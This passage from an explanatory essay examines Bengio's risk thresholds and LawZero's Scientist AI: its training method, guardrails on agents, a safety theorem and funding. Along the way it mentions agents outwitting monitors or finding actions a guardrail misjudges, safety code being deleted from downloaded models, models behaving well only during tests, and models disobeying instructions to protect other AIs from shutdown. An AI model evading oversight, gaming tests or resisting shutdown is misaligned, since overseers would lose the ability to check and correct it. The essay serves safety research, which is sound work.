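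He illustrates the idea with two physicists who discussed the possibility of a nuclear chain reaction in 1939. Enrico Fermi put the chance at 10% and thought the conservative course was to play it down. Leo Szilard thought the conservative course was to assume it would happen and take every necessary precaution. They could have agreed on the 10% and still disagreed about what to do.

This argument works well for precautions that are cheap compared with the harm. Suppose a research programme would cut the chance of human extinction by a tenth. With 8 billion people alive, it would save 8 million lives on average if the chance was 1%, and 160 million if it was 20%. Either would justify spending billions, so a government would not have to decide which estimate was right. The argument also supports Bengio's demand that developers prove their systems safe, as drug companies must, since a regulator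 can require proof without settling on a p(doom).

The threshold is much less helpful when every option carries some risk. Suppose continuing to develop AI has a 5% chance of ending in catastrophe and pausing has a 2% chance, perhaps because AI would have helped to stop a pandemic. A 1% limit rules out both, and would still do so if the numbers were swapped. To choose between them, people have to compare the risks, at least roughly. Bengio wanted 99.999% safety, but Wiblin suggested accepting about 99% because AI could reduce other dangers. Bengio answered that his figure covered only deceptive behaviour by AI, which left open how to weigh one danger against another.

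Bengio faced a choice of this kind when he asked researchers in a letter to leave the frontier companies. He acknowledged that people inside have far more information and resources for doing good than the public, and a company that loses its most careful staff could become more dangerous. He asked them to leave anyway because he thought safety work at the companies was not slowing the race enough. That is a reasonable way to decide without exact probabilities, but it requires comparing the risk if they stay with the risk if they leave. His statement in the letter that "No level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable" doesn't help with that comparison, since both options carry some risk.

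He has also given different limits for acceptable risk. The limit was 1% in 2025 and zero in the October letter, and he told Wiblin that he would be unhappy with anything much above one in a hundred billion billion. His target of 99.999% safety allows a failure rate of 0.001%, a thousandth of the 1% limit. He doesn't say what period the 1% covers, and a 1% chance every year for 50 years amounts to a total chance of almost 40%. Someone who estimates the risk at 20% would have to act under any of these limits, while LeCun's estimate of under 0.01% is well below 1% but could exceed the stricter limits.

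## The research at Mila and LawZero and whether it would lower the risk

Apart from his policy work, Bengio now spends nearly all his time on Scientist AI, a design he thinks could make unintended loss of control extremely unlikely. The 2023 FAQ contains an early hint of this design. In it, Bengio suggested that language models could become "inference machines" with better reasoning, but said many questions about making them safe were still open.

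The proposal took shape at Mila, which 12 of its 13 co-authors gave as an affiliation. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) observed that people combine an understanding of the world with a drive to change it, and that AI companies were building both into their systems. They proposed building a Scientist AI with only the understanding, and made their case "without using any equations". They wanted it to help researchers make discoveries, to check what AI agents do, and to make it safer to develop even more powerful AI.

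On 3 June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, which The Logic describes as a spin-off of Mila, to build the system. The name refers to Isaac Asimov's "zeroth law" of robotics, which forbids a robot to harm humanity. In *Yoshua Bengio launches research group to build safer AI agents*, McIntyre (2025) reported that the non-profit had US$30 million from donors including Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), it had 15 staff and enough money for about 18 months. Later that month, Hemmadi (2025) reported that Sam Ramadori, who had run a company making AI tools for heating and cooling buildings, was joining as executive director and as co-president alongside Bengio.

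### How Scientist AI learns

Companies first train a language model to continue human writing, then adjust it to give responses that people rate highly. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) compared this to training an actor, who can imitate people or please them. He thinks imitation may pass on human drives such as self-preservation to the model. He would rather train something like a psychologist, who tries to explain why people say what they do.

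The first step is to label the training data. Software would mark nearly every piece of text as a "communication act", meaning that a particular source said it. A job candidate who tells an interviewer "I agree with you" may be lying to get the job, but the candidate certainly said it. A second, much smaller category holds established facts, such as verified mathematical proofs, the outputs of computer programs and scientific measurements. Engineers would choose the label for a whole database at a time, so nobody would have to judge each statement.

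The model then learns to explain the data. Suppose the data include someone's claim that the Earth is flat. Training makes the model assign probabilities to possible explanations, including that the Earth really is flat and that the speaker belongs to a group with a false belief. Explanations score well if they are simple and fit the rest of the data. Committed flat-Earthers would call the Earth flat whether or not it was, so by Bayes' rule their claim is very weak evidence, however often they repeat it. Measurements of the planet would look very different if it were flat, so they count heavily against the idea.

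The resulting predictor takes a statement and some context and gives the probability that the statement is true. Ideally this is the Bayesian posterior, which combines an initial preference for simpler explanations with all the data. People could use the label for facts to query the predictor about what is true rather than what someone would say.

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the proofs and program outputs are mainly meant to teach the model this second kind of question. Whether that training would carry over to politics or psychology, where nearly all the data are things people said, is uncertain. He expects that if it didn't, the model would give probabilities far from both 0 and 1, which would be safer than false confidence. But the model could also learn to treat the fact label as a request for what a careful expert would say, and then confidently repeat the experts' mistakes. Bengio,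 Richardson and colleagues (2026) reply in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that a wrong reading should fit the data as a whole less well, though they treat this as an assumption that still needs testing.

Finally, training would never reward Scientist AI for the effects of its answers. Researchers had long considered building an "oracle" that only answers questions. Bengio points out that if they rewarded an oracle for predictions that later proved accurate, it would have a reason to make the world more predictable, at worst by killing everyone. Scientist AI would learn only from a fixed set of past data, and its answers, like a climate model's forecasts, would not depend on what people were going to do with them.

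Bengio and colleagues call this rule "consequence invariance". They illustrate it with a number that goes up or down by one at each step, partly depending on what is predicted. A predictor with a hidden goal could steer the number to +10, for example. A predictor that fully follows the rule must treat up and down as mirror images, so any pull towards +10 from one side comes with an equal pull towards −10 from the other. It therefore can't bring the number to +10 from every starting point. It could still hold the number at zero, which is its own mirror image, so the rule prevents only some kinds of steering.

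### From guardrail to agent

LawZero plans to use the predictor first as a guardrail on existing AI agents. Before an agent acts, the guardrail would estimate the chance that the action causes a particular harm, and block it if the estimate is too high. Companies already use AI models as monitors, but Bengio worries that an agent may outwit a small monitor, and that a monitor as capable as the agent may itself be dishonest. The guardrail only has to predict whether an action would cause harm, so it doesn't need goals.

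The guardrail would also check the predictor's own answers. In the 2026 paper, it compares the risk of harm if the system gives an answer with the risk if it doesn't, using log-odds, or ln(p/(1 − p)). If an answer would raise the chance of a disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, the log-odds rise by about 0.69. They rise by almost the same amount when the chance goes from 1 in a million to 2 in a million, so the guardrail can react to a large relative increase even when the risk is tiny. Bengio thinks society should choose the threshold.

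This comparison assumes that doing nothing is safe. That is reasonable when someone asks an AI how to build a bomb, but less so when an AI agent is running a power grid, where blocking an action could itself cause harm. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that such cases need separate analysis.

Predictions can also influence what they predict. If voters trust an AI's forecast of an election, whichever candidate it names might win because of the forecast. Developers would therefore ask the predictor what would happen if it published each possible answer, then use ordinary code to choose between the answers by rules that people can inspect.

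In the second stage, LawZero would build an agent from the predictor by using it to estimate how likely each action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. If developers trained the agent separately from its guardrail, it might learn to find harmful actions that the guardrail misjudges, much as people find ways to jailbreak chatbots. Bengio would use one neural network for both and avoid optimizing the agent heavily in areas where the guardrail's estimates are uncertain.

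### What the theorem guarantees

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the system would have a vanishingly small chance of achieving a "challenging and harmful" goal of its own accord. The 2026 paper proves a theorem behind this claim, but only for the predictor. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it, with the guardrail on, raises the log-odds of a chosen harm by more than a set limit, compared with a system that never answers. In simplified notation, the theorem is:

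P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ M × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of loss before training, when the predictors' settings are random. Loss is the measure of error that training tries to reduce. M is the most that training can multiply that share. The proof takes a few lines, because if the share after training is at most M × R at every level of loss, it is at most M × R overall.

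If R is one in a billion and M is 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. If M is instead a billion, the theorem guarantees nothing. Nobody can calculate either number in practice, so the guarantee depends on informal reasons for thinking they are small.

Bengio and colleagues argue that R should be small because serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. In one of their examples, a mental-health chatbot gradually harms 100 users, and the guardrail has to wrongly approve 100 critical messages to each of them. If 1% of predictors made any given one of these 10,000 mistakes, and the mistakes were independent, the share of predictors making all of them would be 10^−20,000.

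The theorem doesn't require independence, as they note, but the calculation of that tiny number does. A single false belief, such as the belief that flattery is harmless, could produce all 10,000 mistakes, and the share might then be close to 1%.

Bengio also asks what evil could come from a randomly initialised neural network. Nearly all such networks can do almost nothing. But R also covers the extremely rare ones that happen to perform as well as a trained model, and it is much less obvious that few of those are dangerous. Researchers could test this by searching for dangerous predictors at a given level of loss. Finding many would refute the claim that few are dangerous, but finding none would not prove it.

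The argument for a small M is that if training never rewards steering the world, it should favour dangerous predictors only by accident. Bengio said in the interview that adding random noise to training helps secure the guarantee, but the paper leaves the effect of noise on M for further study.

The guarantee also requires developers to train the model from scratch. The argument about random networks does not apply if they start from an ordinary language model, because that model may already have hidden goals. They also need data that reveal the relevant dangers, since even a perfectly honest predictor could let through a harm that its data gave no sign of.

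The theorem doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, maliciously designed training data or interactions between predictors. It also doesn't cover agents built on the predictor, though Bengio says he can reuse the same kind of mathematics for them. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one layer of a wider system that also needs independent verification and operational controls.

### Which part of the 20% it would reduce

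In Bengio's 2023 formula, Scientist AI would mainly reduce PC, the chance of loss of control. How much that lowers the total risk depends on how much of the danger comes from misuse, which PB represents. Suppose superhuman AI has a 50% chance of arriving in time and defences have a 67% chance of failing. If PB is 20% and PC is 50%, the total risk is 20%, and cutting PC to a tenth lowers it to 8%. If PB is 50% and PC is 20%, the total is again 20%, but the same cut lowers it only to 17%.

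A tenfold cut would be hard to achieve, because statement C comes true if anyone makes such an AI autonomous and dangerously misaligned. If nine companies switch to a safe design and a tenth doesn't, the tenth could still make C true.

Better defences would help against misuse as well. In both examples, halving the chance that defences fail would halve the total to 10%. Guardrails on other companies' agents and trustworthy AI that helps people defend their computer systems could both help lower that chance. Strictly, statement D counts only existing defences, so these would have to be in place before the dangerous system arrived.

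A guardrail could also block a customer's request for help with a weapon, which would lower PB a little. It would offer much less protection against whoever runs the system. Bengio noted in his 2025 talk that people who download a model can delete the lines of code for its safety checks. The same would be true of a Scientist AI if its developers released it openly or someone stole it. A government that wanted to use one for repression could also choose its own definition of harm.

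### Objections and Bengio's replies

A predictor such as a Scientist AI is easy to turn into an agent, because anyone who has one could ask which action would best achieve a goal and then carry it out. Bengio now treats this as an advantage, since he plans to build his own agent this way. The approach works for developers who also ask whether the action is safe, but others could skip that question, and a better predictor would make their agent more capable.

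Wiblin questioned whether imitation was the main problem, because companies are deliberately training AI to pursue goals, which seemed to him more dangerous. Bengio worries about both. He gave the example of models that disobey instructions to protect other AIs from shutdown, which is human behaviour and doesn't obviously help a model earn rewards. If Wiblin is right, though, companies could remove much of the danger by giving up reinforcement learning, without relabelling all their data. Michael Cohen, a co-author of both Scientist AI papers, also wrote *Imitation learning is probably existentially safe* (2025) with Marcus Hutter.

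Scientist AI might also be less capable than ordinary models, since it can't learn by trying things out. Bengio says it could learn from records of what other agents did and what happened next. It could also estimate which experiment would best distinguish between two theories. He expects it to be more capable than ordinary models, because it would reason in explicit steps and learn causes, which tend to stay the same when circumstances change. Wiblin doubted this because, if it were true, companies would have a strong reason to invest in the idea. Bengio answered that companies didn't really understand it, partly because he had not yet published the mathematics.

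Only experiments can settle this, and the 2026 paper leaves them for later. It lists requirements for the labelling software but doesn't include a finished version. Bengio plans to train small models, with fewer than about 10 billion parameters, from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. He also wants to retrain larger existing models with his method and see whether they become less deceptive without losing ability. LawZero has already found that most of the openly available models it tried did worse on standard tests after a little extra training on any data, probably because their developers had trained them too closely to those tests. This makes it hard to tell whether Bengio's method reduces a model's ability.

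Improving current methods may do more good, and sooner, than developing a new one. Wiblin imagined that today's practices carry a 50% chance of disaster and that simple fixes could reduce it to 10%. A perfect new method could then remove at most the remaining 10 percentage points. Bengio replied that people should do both, since his research would cost a fraction of what the companies spend. He also expects the fixes to become less reliable as models get better at recognising tests and behaving well only during them.

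Wiblin's example compares everything the two approaches could achieve, but a donor needs to know what the next million dollars would achieve. Most people entering technical AI safety already work on improving current methods, so the next million may well achieve more if spent on a neglected alternative that has a real chance of working.

The hardest objection to answer is that companies may not adopt the method in time. A guardrail as large as the agent it checks would roughly double the computing power needed, though Bengio thinks a specialised one could be smaller. He wants to retrain an existing model and release it early as a rough version, to gain time to develop the agent, which he said might take "more years than months". Companies are likely to use this rough version first. Bengio admitted that the mathematical guarantee probably wouldn't apply to it, but thought it would probably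 be fine.

### Money and staff

Money was also a constraint. LawZero (2025) announced a grant from the Gates Foundation on 25 August. The grant brought the total raised to more than US$35 million, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*. Bengio gave about the same figure for philanthropy in the spring of 2026, when he was negotiating with several governments. Canada had already signed a letter of intent to be a "meaningful backer", The Logic reported. According to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026), the two countries had also identified LawZero's work as a possible area of cooperation.

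On 16 September, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to CAN$300 million. Soltys (2026) reports in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* that the money will help LawZero open an office in Berlin and set up a partnership for computing power in Canada. Ramadori has said that the staff could grow from about 40 to 100 within a year. Bengio had told 80,000 Hours that hundreds of millions of dollars would be enough to show that the method works, but training a full-scale model from scratch would take billions.
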